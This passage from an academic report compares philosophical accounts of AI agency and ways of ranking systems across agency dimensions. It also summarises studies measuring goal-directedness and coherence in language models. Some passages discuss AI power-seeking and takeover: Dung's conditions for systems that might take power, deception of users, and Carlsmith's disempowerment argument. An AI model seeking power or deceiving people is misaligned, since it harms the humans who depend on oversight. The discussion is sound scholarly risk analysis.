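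Dung's treatment of the calculator seems to support this view. A model that produces one likely word does not obviously maintain a state any more than a calculator that produces one correct sum does. If Dung gave up the claim about text prediction, a raw language model would not count as an agent at all.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a similar objection, that talk of AI systems as agents is just a useful heuristic. It replies that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of such talk is at least good evidence that they are agents. This leaves open how useful the talk has to be. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a measure based on Dennett's idea that can be computed even when the system's utility function is unknown, but someone would still have to choose a cut-off for agency.

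### Six virtues and the risk of power-seeking

Dung defends the account by its usefulness, while staying neutral on whether it describes what agency really is. A good account, Dung argues, should have six virtues:

- it allows agency to have different origins, such as evolution or design;
- it allows agency in different materials, such as brains or silicon;
- it gives agency its own explanatory role, separate from intelligence or sentience;
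- it stays close to established usage;
- it settles, for most kinds of beings, whether they are agents;
- it conveys detailed information about how agents differ.

The first two virtues favour accounts that allow for artificial agents. Dung acknowledges assuming that artificial agents are conceivable, arguing that an account that excluded them couldn't explain the differences between AI systems. This will not persuade someone who thinks agency depends on being alive, since other concepts could explain those differences.

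Dung also uses the account to ask which AI systems might try to take power from humans. Minimal goal-directedness is necessary, because behaviour with no aim won't systematically accumulate power. A system that depends on prompts can't keep gathering resources by itself, and people can stop helping a system that depends on them to carry out its actions. Taking power would probably also require long plans. Intentionality could raise or lower the risk, because a system that reflects on its goals may be harder to predict, but some philosophers think it would be less prone to seek power.

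Low scores don't guarantee safety. Dung points out that some humans could suppress others using a system that lacks autonomy or efficacy, and that such a system could do enormous harm by deceiving the people it talks to. It might also find ways to become more autonomous.

### Bent's requirements and grades

Bent wanted a vocabulary that would let researchers compare systems and benchmarks, so she begins with three requirements for any agent:

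- environmental impact: the system can change its environment in a meaningful and lasting way that others can observe or measure;
- goal-directed behaviour: it pursues objectives by planning and acting over several steps, and adapts its goals to the environment instead of optimising a fixed target;
- state awareness: it keeps a representation of its environment that influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

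The objectives may come from someone else. Bent then grades each agent as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions, and gives examples of the lowest and highest grades:

| Dimension | Threshold | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | a factory arm that picks up parts from set places | a household robot that chooses the right utensils to cook a meal |
| Goal-directed behaviour | a stock-keeping system that reorganises a section of the warehouse as stock changes | a tutor that sets abstract aims and revises its plans as a student progresses |
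| Temporal coherence | a smart home that remembers recent preferences | a research system that connects new results with approaches that failed months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | a document classifier that improves only in periodic training sessions | a traffic system that applies lessons from one district to another |
| Autonomy | a trading program that falls back on preset limits | a factory controller that works out how to handle an unprecedented set of breakdowns |

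A standard robot vacuum cleaner meets the requirements. Bent grades it as intermediate on temporal coherence, because it stores a map and its cleaning history, and on autonomy, because it returns to its charger when the battery runs low. It is at the threshold for environmental interaction and goals. It is weakest on learning, because it cannot improve with experience.

That last grade conflicts with one of Bent's exclusions. She denies that static expert systems, which give predefined responses, are agents, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't among the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner doesn't learn either. An expert system that only gives advice would presumably fail the environmental impact requirement anyway, so Bent hardly needs to appeal to learning. Her use of the document classifier to illustrate the threshold grade for learning is also odd, because she reserves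 the grades for agents and says that basic classifiers are not agents.

Some systems are borderline cases. A language model with tools may qualify as an agent if it actually changes its environment, keeps track of the situation and pursues goals. A recommendation system may also qualify, but many only match statistical patterns. Bent warns that two systems with similar designs can differ in whether they qualify, so evaluators have to examine how each one works in practice.

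Some researchers prefer a broad definition because a strict one might discourage creative work or exclude valuable research. Bent replies that the term's current breadth does more harm than good and that the graded dimensions preserve flexibility. This reply is only partly convincing, because the graded dimensions apply only to systems that meet the minimum conditions.

Another objection is that five dimensions oversimplify complex systems. Bent responds that the framework doesn't reduce agenticness to a yes-or-no property and that researchers can add dimensions later. To critics who think nobody could impose new terminology on such a decentralised field, she says that researchers can adopt it wherever they find it useful. She also thinks confusion is worse than the effort of changing established habits. Voluntary adoption is realistic, but if only some researchers adopt the terminology,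 the field will have one more definition of "agent".

### Hidden requirements in the four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state two requirements for agency in passing, though they don't explicitly set a minimum. In describing level 0 of goal complexity, they write that an entity that doesn't pursue a goal is not an agent. When they introduce efficacy, they write that an entity that can't interact with and influence an environment is not an agent either.

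The efficacy scale contradicts the second requirement because its lowest level describes "an AI agent" that can observe its environment but not affect it. The simplest repair is to treat the word "agent" there as a mistake and read level 0 on both scales as "not an agent". A camera system that only watched would then not count as an agent, however sophisticated its analysis, but it would have some efficacy if it could alert a guard.

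Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach no such rule to level 0 of autonomy, although they say agents act with "limited external control". A system that can act only as its principal dictates doesn't fit that description very well. They also call the four systems they profile kinds of "AI agent or proto-agent", without saying which are agents and which are proto-agents.

### One chatbot, three verdicts

A plain chatbot, with no tools and no memory of past conversations, gets a different result from each account:

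| | Bent | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a goal | no, it only reacts | yes, it handles complicated requests | yes, accurate text prediction |
| Affects its environment | no | yes, through its readers | no, its readers do the acting |
| Is autonomous | not graded | partly, it composes answers unaided | no, it waits for a prompt |
| Needs lasting memory to be an agent | yes, and lacks it | no | no |
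| Result | not an agent | above zero on every scale | an agent, but without autonomy or efficacy |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's column follows their profile of ChatGPT-3.5.

The three accounts largely agree on what a chatbot does but differ on what should count toward agency. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to sell their house, and they do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat this as influence in a mediated environment. Dung does not count it toward the chatbot's agency, because the human fully controls what happens in the world. Bent regards a basic chatbot as a simple mapping from inputs to outputs.

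Bent also sets a much stricter condition on goals than Dung does. Dung requires only that attributing a goal helps with prediction, so a goal that concerns only the text is enough. Bent requires a strategy that extends over several steps, such as steering a conversation towards what the user ultimately wants, so a chatbot could easily meet Dung's condition without meeting Bent's.

A zero therefore means different things in Dung's account and in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's treatment of efficacy is more useful to a regulator worried about manipulation, because a persuasive chatbot can do serious harm solely by influencing its readers. Dung's is better for finding out whether people could stop a system by refusing to cooperate.

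Giving the chatbot tools and memory would bring the verdicts closer together. It could then change files or send messages directly, so Dung would credit it with some efficacy, and Bent might accept it as an agent. On Dung's account, it would still lack autonomy until it could start acting without a prompt.

### Agents that maintain themselves

Other writers require several conditions at once, so that a high score on one can't make up for failing another. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use three conditions that Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009:

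- individuality: the system produces or sustains itself and so distinguishes itself from its environment;
- normativity: it has norms of its own, which arise from what it needs to keep going;
- interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its actions, and adjusts its exchanges with the environment according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism constantly rebuilds its own machinery and the membrane around it. Because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, sugar is good for it and poisons are bad. It also moves towards what is good for it. Barandiaran and Almendros think that in humans a network of habits can sustain itself in a similar way, which gives people goals beyond staying alive. The third condition, that the agent itself must act, excludes cases such as a patient whose nurse does exactly what the patient needs.

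Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. A model doesn't maintain itself, and it isn't clear what "itself" would refer to, since it could mean the text being processed, the network or the hardware. Its norms come from outside, through the error measure developers use in training, and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. It also responds passively to prompts.

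A model fails the asymmetry condition only partly, because it feeds its own output back into its input, and developers can add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. These additions can make a model less reactive, but it still has no norms of its own.

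As evidence for this, they say that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. Agents that check their own results, like those Osmani describes, weaken this example. The underlying claim still holds, because people supply the standard that these agents check their results against.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same three conditions and found that every AI system meets them. A program's hardware or software sets it apart from its surroundings, it uses computing resources to affect them, and its designers give it a goal, such as minimising errors. Longin took this as a sign that the conditions are too loose to distinguish between AI systems, and proposed a scale with further kinds of agency between this minimal kind and full intentional action.

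The two verdicts differ mainly because Longin relaxes the original conditions, while Barandiaran and Almendros apply them more faithfully. Longin summarises normativity as requiring a system to generate its own norms, but a goal written in by a programmer does not meet that requirement. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) loosens normativity in the same way, restating it as behaviour guided by specific goals. It then lists normativity as one of four conditions of agenticness, alongside interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

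Those conditions can be disputed. An artificial system that sustained itself and developed its own norms could qualify, but how well it performed would have no bearing on whether it did. Fenoglio (2026) reaches a similar position from the philosophy of language in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that only the human in a conversation with a language model enforces correctness and bears responsibility, and that more capable models would not change this.

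On such views, a model that breaks into a company's computers is no more an agent than one that writes poems. That may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide which model to monitor. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably agree, because they argue that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics overlook what the models can do to society.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also requires several conditions together, but they pick out dangerous systems and don't define agency. The report examines an argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, and the argument concerns systems with three properties:

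- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion;
- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world;
- strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans.

Only agentic planning resembles the conditions in the other accounts, and Carlsmith says it isn't very different from agency itself. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system's internal workings can differ from the traveller's, as long as they are close enough to justify the same kinds of predictions.

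Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and some self-driving cars as agentic planners. He excludes thermostats, forest fires and randomly twitching robots because they do nothing close enough to using a model of the world to pursue outcomes. His reason for excluding the robots is much the same as Dung's, but he doesn't need to mention their autonomy.

Carlsmith doesn't require an agentic planner to have any particular opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions may count as one, but only if it chooses its answers to promote its objectives. A language model doesn't qualify just because it writes an excellent business plan when asked, and its output alone may not reveal whether it is planning in the relevant sense.

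Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems that meet all three conditions. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go, so it lacks strategic awareness and the argument doesn't apply to it. Carlsmith can exclude it without denying that it is an agent. Meeting all three conditions doesn't prove that a system is dangerous, since he deliberately set the capability condition low enough to include some systems that might pose little threat by themselves.

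## Comparing profiles and combining scores

If agency has several dimensions, it isn't obvious what it means to say that one AI system is more agentic than another. Dung suggests two readings. The speaker may have one particular dimension in mind, and should then say which. Otherwise the claim is about agency as a whole, and Dung holds that it is true if the first system dominates the second, meaning that it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

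Dung presents dominance as sufficient for system A to be more agentic than system B, without quite saying that it is necessary. But Dung doesn't assume that there is always a meaningful answer to which system is more agentic. When each scores higher on some dimension, A may simply be more agentic in some respects and B in others.

### What dominance can rank

The four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled illustrate how far this rule applies. Their levels of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, in that order, are 3, 1, 2, 1 for AlphaGo; 2, 2, 3, 3 for ChatGPT-3.5; 3, 3, 4, 3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and 4, 4, 4, 2 for Waymo's taxi. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel neither rank the systems nor add up the levels, so any rankings and totals derived from their numbers here are this report's own.

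Dominance ranks three of the six pairs among the four systems. Claude ranks above ChatGPT because they tie on generality and Claude is higher on the other three dimensions. Claude also ranks above AlphaGo because they tie on autonomy and Claude is higher on the rest. Waymo ranks above AlphaGo because it is higher on all four dimensions. But Waymo doesn't dominate Claude or ChatGPT, because both are more general, and ChatGPT doesn't dominate AlphaGo, because AlphaGo is more autonomous.

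Changing a single disputed rating can overturn one of these results. If AlphaGo's autonomy had been rated 4, as it easily could have been, Claude would no longer dominate it. Dominance also leaves unranked some pairs of systems that few people would hesitate to rank. For example, a system with levels 5, 5, 5, 2 doesn't dominate one with levels 1, 1, 1, 3.

Longer lists make the problem worse. Suppose that two systems never tie, and that each is equally likely to be ahead on any dimension, whatever happens on the others. With n dimensions, the chance that one of them dominates the other is

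2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

One system dominates another if it scores higher on every dimension. If two systems are equally likely to score higher on each dimension, independently of the others, the chance that one dominates is 1 in 8 for four dimensions and 1 in 128 for the eight attributes that Raji and Bashir compiled. Dominance will be more common if high scores tend to go together in real systems.

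### Sums, minimums and majorities

To rank every pair, someone has to choose an aggregation rule. The most familiar one multiplies each level by a weight and adds the results:

total = w₁ × autonomy + w₂ × efficacy + w₃ × goal complexity + w₄ × generality

With equal weights of 1, Waymo gets 14, Claude 13, ChatGPT 10 and AlphaGo 7. Waymo is one level above Claude on autonomy and on efficacy, one level below on generality, and equal on goal complexity, so it scores higher than Claude only if w₁ + w₂ > w₄. Someone worried about road accidents would probably accept that weighting. Someone studying which jobs AI might replace could reasonably give generality more weight than autonomy and efficacy together, which would put Claude first.

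One could also multiply the levels, or judge each system by its lowest level, on the grounds that a system that plans very well but can't act has little agency. Majority rule places one system above another if it is higher on more dimensions than it is lower. Another option is to rank by autonomy first and use efficacy only to break ties.

| Rule | Waymo | Claude 3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
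| Sum with equal weights | 14 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Product | 128 | 108 | 36 | 6 |
| Lowest level | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Majority rule | first | second | third | fourth |
| Autonomy, then efficacy | first | second | fourth | third |

Rankings by the sum, the product or the lowest level all depend on how the levels are numbered. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels form ordinal scales, so the numbers give only an order. We may therefore relabel generality level 3 as 5, provided that levels 4 and 5 move up too, say to 6 and 7. Claude's total then becomes 15 while Waymo's stays at 14, which reverses their ranking although neither system has changed. The ranking by lowest level also reverses if generality level 2 becomes 4 and the higher levels become 5, 6 and 7, because Waymo's lowest level is then 4 and Claude's is still 3.

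Majority rule survives any such relabelling, because it asks only which system is higher on each dimension. It also ranks all four systems. Its trouble appears with other profiles, such as these three invented ones:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Research assistant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Household robot with a remote operator | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

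The trading program scores higher than the research assistant on autonomy and efficacy, and the research assistant scores higher than the robot on autonomy and generality. But the robot scores higher than the trading program on efficacy and generality, so the ranking is circular. In voting theory, this is called Condorcet's paradox.

### Dimensions as voters

The comparison with elections goes further. We can treat each dimension as a voter and each AI system as a candidate, so that the autonomy scale "votes" for Waymo first and ChatGPT last. A rule for combining dimensions is then a voting rule, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 applies to it. Adapted to dimensions, it concerns six conditions that a good rule might be expected to meet:

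- It uses only the order of the systems on each dimension, so relabelling the levels never changes the result.
- It ranks every pair of systems, and never in a circle.
- It works for any possible combination of scores.
- If one system is higher than another on every dimension, it ranks higher overall.
- The ranking of two systems depends only on the scores of those two.
- No single dimension is a dictator, meaning that whichever system is higher on it always ranks higher overall.

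Arrow proved that no rule meets all six conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes that this result holds in all but the very simplest cases, and it already applies when there are three systems to compare.

A simplified version with two dimensions shows why. Suppose a pair of systems is split, with one higher on autonomy and the other on efficacy. If only the order counts, the size of the gaps can't help, so we can assume that the rule treats all split pairs alike. If it always favours the system that is higher on one particular dimension, that dimension is a dictator. The remaining option is to rank the two systems equal. Now suppose A has levels 3 and 2 on autonomy and efficacy, B has 2 and 1, and C has 1 and 3. A and C are split, so they are equal, and so are B and C. A and B must then be equal too, although A is higher on both dimensions. Arrow's full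 proof covers any number of dimensions and doesn't assume that split pairs are treated alike.

Every rule for ranking systems by these profiles must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Dominance leaves some pairs unranked. Majority rule can produce a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Ranking by autonomy first means that autonomy alone determines the order of any two systems that differ on it. Sums, products and minimums use more information than how the systems rank on each dimension.

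### Which condition to give up

D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply this result to ordinary words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "democratic". One person can have a better heart than another but weaker muscles, and people still compare their overall health. If Arrow's conditions all applied to such words, overall comparisons would be incoherent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that hard to believe, since people seem to make them without difficulty.

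They consider it almost incontestable that something higher on every dimension ranks higher overall. Weaker versions of the demand that a rule handle every possible combination of scores also lead to impossibility results. One might drop the full demand because some combinations are so unlikely that nobody needs to plan for them, such as a system with level 5 generality and no goal at all.

That leaves two more promising options. One is to accept gaps or circles in the ranking. Accepting gaps allows dominance, and accepting circles allows majority rule. Each can be proved to be the only rule that meets its own further set of conditions, but both proofs assume that all dimensions count equally. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that equal weight makes sense for voters because they are entitled to fair treatment, a reason that doesn't apply to dimensions. They also think that dominance leaves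 far too many pairs unranked.

The other option, which they prefer for many words, is to say that the dimensions give more than an order. Temperature has an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. Weighted sums are acceptable if the dimensions have interval scales and a gap on one dimension can be compared with a gap on another. Mass has a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. With ratio scales, a weighted product works even without comparing units across dimensions, because changing the unit on one dimension multiplies every system's result by the same factor.

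Neither option determines the weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that overall comparisons are usually vague, as "tall" is. Suppose Bill has strong muscles and a mediocre heart, while Suzy's muscles are slightly weaker. If Suzy's heart improves in tiny steps, she is less healthy than Bill at the start and healthier at the end, but no particular step seems to make the difference. Something similar would happen if Claude's efficacy rose gradually while Waymo stayed the same.

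On this view, "A is more agentic than B" is definitely true if it holds under every acceptable rule, and definitely false if it fails under all of them. This ranks more pairs than dominance does, because it excludes plainly silly weights. Suppose that the levels are evenly spaced, that every dimension has some weight, and that no dimension outweighs the other three together. Waymo then ranks above ChatGPT, and ChatGPT above AlphaGo, whatever the exact weights. Only the order of Waymo and Claude remains open, since weights of 15% for autonomy, 15% for efficacy, 30% for goal complexity and 40% for generality put Claude ahead. That seems about right, because this is the one pair on which informed people might disagree. But the result depends on the levels being evenly spaced, which nobody has shown.

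Dung, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Chan and colleagues also appear to leave open how much weight each dimension of AI agency has in the overall comparison. In Dung's case this isn't an oversight, because Dung holds that some comparisons may have no answer. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, who lean towards thinking that one of any two things is always at least as healthy or athletic as the other, would say instead that Waymo and Claude do have an order, but that it is indeterminate which order it is. The difference matters little to a regulator, who can't use either view to identify the more agentic system.

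Weights could also come from a panel of experts, but this adds disagreements among the experts to the conflicts between dimensions. List (2002) shows in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* that any procedure meeting conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant, even if each person has a favourite option on each dimension and likes others less the further they are from it. List suggests putting the dimensions in order of priority, much like ranking by autonomy and then efficacy. This is workable, but it ranks AlphaGo above ChatGPT because of a one-level difference in autonomy, regardless of what else ChatGPT can do.

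### Dimensions with different kinds of scale

Measuring one dimension better can leave the dimensions on different types of scale. If task length were the measure of goal complexity, for example, the scores would be in hours, which form a ratio scale, but autonomy would still have levels that give only an order. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) studies this kind of mixture. One could treat the hours as mere levels, but this would discard the extra information gained by measuring. Inventing extra information about autonomy, for example by scoring each system by how many others it outranks, would be arbitrary.

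An impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya makes the difficulty precise. She divides the dimensions into groups, allows comparisons only within a group, and imposes conditions like Arrow's. She also requires continuity, meaning that tiny changes in the scores can't overturn a clear ranking. Under every rule that meets these conditions, one group alone determines the ranking, and the others don't even break ties. Hedden and Nebel find this result incredible, because a feature that never affects how democratic a country is can hardly be a dimension of democracy. For agency, a ranking based on task length and autonomy levels would have to ignore one of them.

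Hedden and Nebel reject several ways out. They think comparing across dimensions makes no sense in many cases, such as asking whether a person's knowledge is greater than their pleasure. Giving up continuity would allow a tiny difference on one dimension to outweigh enormous differences on others. Another proposal is to let the weights vary with the subject. The philosopher Michael Morreau suggests this for scientific theories, where simplicity might matter more in physics than in ecology. Hedden and Nebel answer that if the weights seem to vary, we probably haven't found the fundamental dimensions yet.

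Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to replace bare numbers with the quantities themselves, such as 5 kilograms. Suppose that two people measure the same objects, and one writes down numbers twice as large as the other's. This person may believe the objects are twice as long, or may have measured in half inches instead of inches. The standard mathematical framework doesn't distinguish these cases, so it requires the overall ranking to stay the same in both, although only a change of units clearly justifies that. Once quantities replace the numbers, the requirement loses its obvious justification, and without it many rules satisfy the remaining conditions.

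The relabelling of generality therefore shows only that "add the numbers" is a poor rule, because its results depend on arbitrary labels. Someone could instead state a rule in terms of what systems do, for example that being able to work in several different domains, and not just on closely related tasks, counts for as much as no longer needing a person for critical decisions. How Waymo and Claude compare under such a rule doesn't depend on the numbers we assign to the levels, and the rule is a substantive claim about agency that people can dispute. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular rule, and they allow that it may be indeterminate which one applies to a given concept. They answer an argument that overall rankings are impossible, but anyone who proposes a ranking still has to justify how much each dimension counts relative to the others.

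### What "in combination" adds

Chan and colleagues say that their four characteristics tend to increase agency "especially in combination". The word "especially" suggests that the characteristics strengthen one another. Long-term planning, for instance, might add little to the agency of a system whose every action needs human approval, but a great deal to that of a system that acts directly. The phrase could also have the weaker meaning that a system with more of the characteristics is more agentic, which any sum with positive weights allows for.

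Multiplying levels, unlike adding them, makes the effect of one more level of planning depend on the system's other levels. For example, suppose three systems have planning and directness of impact at levels 4 and 1, 1 and 4, and 3 and 2. Each sum is 5, but the products are 4, 4 and 6, so the most balanced system ranks first by product. Raising planning by one level adds 1 to the product if directness is 1, and 4 if directness is 4.

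Multiplying the scores would also fit Chan and colleagues' description of the factory robot as autonomous but not an agent. Engineers have specified its every movement, so it could score zero for underspecification, which would make the product zero. Adding the scores would still give the robot some agency for acting directly on the car body. Chan and colleagues don't give such scores or propose a formula.

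Multiplication has a cost, however, because it makes every dimension a minimum condition. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome lack efficacy but are still agents, and a product of all five dimensions would give them zero. Dung's account fits a mixed formula better, with goal-directedness as a multiplier and the other dimensions inside a sum:

agency = goal-directedness × (1 + autonomy + efficacy + planning + intentionality)

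A system without goals then scores zero, while a person who can't move still scores highly. Dung doesn't propose this formula either, and like any other, it requires meaningful numbers.

As long as no level is zero, multiplying levels gives the same ranking as adding them with different spacing, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the spacing is arbitrary, we can't tell from a ranking whether planning and directness strengthen each other or whether someone has numbered the levels differently. "Especially in combination" therefore has a definite meaning only if the scales measure more than order, or if lacking one characteristic altogether cancels out the rest.

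### Whether anyone needs a total

Perhaps nobody should combine the scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy to decide how closely to monitor a system and generality to decide how broadly rules should apply, and neither decision requires a total. A total would also hide important differences, since a robot and a chatbot with the same total may need completely different precautions. This is a good argument against ranking agents by their total scores.

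Keeping the four scores separate doesn't avoid aggregation entirely, because one of them, the efficacy level, already weights and combines ratings of impact and environment.

A law on AI agents also has to classify each product as an agent or not, but it can do this without combining the product's scores into a total. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss the linguist Galit Sassoon's proposal that different words combine thresholds differently. On her account, someone is healthy if they reach the threshold on every dimension of health, sick if they reach it on any dimension of sickness, and intelligent if they reach it on enough dimensions of intelligence.

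Accounts of AI agency use all three patterns. The 2025 AI Agent Index required all four of its agency criteria, Dung's fallback rule requires the minimum on only one dimension, and Ngo asks for high scores on most criteria, a pattern that resembles a cluster concept. With a threshold of level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the choice matters a great deal:

| Requirement | Systems that count |
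|---|---|
| Level 3 on every dimension | Claude 3.5 |
| Level 3 on at least three dimensions | Claude 3.5, Waymo |
| Level 3 on at least one dimension | all four |

None of these tests needs weights, and relabelling the levels doesn't change their results if the threshold is relabelled to match. But the strictest test would exempt a driverless taxi on public roads because it can only drive, while covering an assistant that operates a web browser. That is the wrong result for a law about physical safety, so its drafters should leave generality out of the test or set a lower threshold for it. They would have to make that choice for each purpose whether or not they calculated a total score.

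Thresholds are also poor at ranking the systems that pass. A system at level 3 on every dimension reaches the same number of thresholds as one at level 5 on every dimension. D'Ambrosio and Hedden raise this objection to Sassoon's tentative suggestion that comparisons work by counting thresholds. On their own account, a person is athletic if they rank at least as high overall as some standard example, so the account still requires an overall ranking.

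The first AI Agent Index used ChatGPT-4o as a standard of this kind. Many specialised products would be more autonomous than that chatbot but less general, so dominance couldn't have ranked them against it. The separate generality requirement settled some of these cases. For the rest, the compilers must have traded one characteristic against another, though they published no weights.

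## Whether the dimensions vary independently

If a high score on one dimension always came with high scores on the rest, regulators could learn no more from an agentic profile than from a single number. Separability is the claim that the dimensions vary independently. It can mean that we can conceive of a system high on one dimension and low on another, that scores are uncorrelated across existing systems, or that someone can change one dimension without changing the others.

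One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, we can imagine a tall house with one room, even though taller houses have more rooms in most towns. An owner can also add a room without adding height, by putting up a wall. We can work out what is conceivable by thinking alone, but measuring a correlation requires scores for many systems, and finding the effect of a change requires an experiment.

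### Independence by definition

Dung claims it is conceptually possible for a system with minimal goal-directedness to score high on any selection of the other four dimensions and low on the rest. Most combinations are easy to imagine. A robot that waits for someone to switch it on, but then cooks a meal without help, has high efficacy and low autonomy. A video game character that starts acting by itself and learns as it goes has high autonomy and low efficacy, because it affects only a virtual world.

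Planning is harder to separate from learning, because Dung counts planning only if it is learned. Suppose a chess program searches twelve moves ahead using only knowledge that its programmers wrote in. It can give up a knight now to win the queen later, but its planning score should be zero because it has learned nothing. Yet Dung also says we can know that AlphaGo can plan just from knowing that it runs Monte Carlo simulations, which play out many possible continuations of a game. A hand-written program can run such simulations too. Dung could reply that the program does learn, since it works out the value of each sacrifice afresh, but this requires counting working something out as learning.

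High autonomy, like planning, requires learning. This doesn't refute Dung, since a planner that waits for prompts still has low autonomy, and a self-starting learner that pursues only immediate rewards still plans badly. But a system that had never been able to learn would have no planning and at most minimal autonomy.

High intentionality seems compatible with low planning, but not with no planning at all. Someone who never thought more than a minute ahead could still reflect on why they were about to eat the last biscuit, and decide against it. But suppose a creature wants the food in a box and has learned that a key opens the box. If it can combine its beliefs with its desires, as Dung requires, it should come to want the key. It would then value the key for what it makes possible later, which is Dung's minimum for planning. So Dung's claim holds for high and low scores, but not for zero.

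Even if the dimensions were completely independent conceptually, real systems' scores on them might still be correlated. Dung expects the ability to make long, coherent plans to correlate strongly with general intelligence, and thinks that even minimal planning and intentionality require some intelligence. If that is right, planning and intentionality will probably increase together because intelligence contributes to both.

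### Goal-directedness apart from ability

General ability also makes goal-directedness difficult to measure, because a model that fails at a task may lack the skill or may be pursuing the goal only weakly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests an agent's capabilities before altering its environment. The agent coped with changes that kept the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The method separates skill from goal-directedness in one agent, but measuring the correlation between them would require testing many agents.

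Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared eight models. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and the model actually averages 16.5 cm. It achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with little ability can still score 1 if it does as well as that ability allows.

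To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. They asked the model only to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that accurately throughout the task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

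Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable trait.

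Goal-directedness also seemed to have little to do with skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they had to plan the arrangement too. Everitt and colleagues saw only a weak trend in performance when they ranked the models by goal-directedness.

This is good evidence that goal-directedness and skill are different things, but weaker evidence that they are uncorrelated. With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The formula also contributes to the result, because a model that does very well on the separate parts has a larger denominator and so scores lower for the same towers.

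The measure captures effort towards a goal that someone else has set. It is only a proxy for Dung's goal-directedness, whose high level depends on how a system chooses its actions. A model might use its full ability out of trained habit, and so score well without choosing its actions in the way that level requires.

### Coherence and the length of reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided its error into two parts:

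error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent tendency.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and other tasks. Errors were more incoherent where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more incoherent, although about as accurate. This suggests that the pattern does not arise only because hard questions require more thought and produce more scattered mistakes.

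Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy. The measure makes this sound worse than it is, as two invented models show:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 4 | 1 |
| Variance | 4 | 2 |
| Total error | 8 | 3 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 67% |

The larger model's answers vary half as much as the smaller one's, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen even faster.

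Ngo uses "coherence" to mean unity behind a plan, and error-incoherence is a proxy for only part of this. It measures consistency across separate attempts at a task with a known answer. A model that firmly held a goal unrelated to the task might answer at random and therefore appear highly incoherent.

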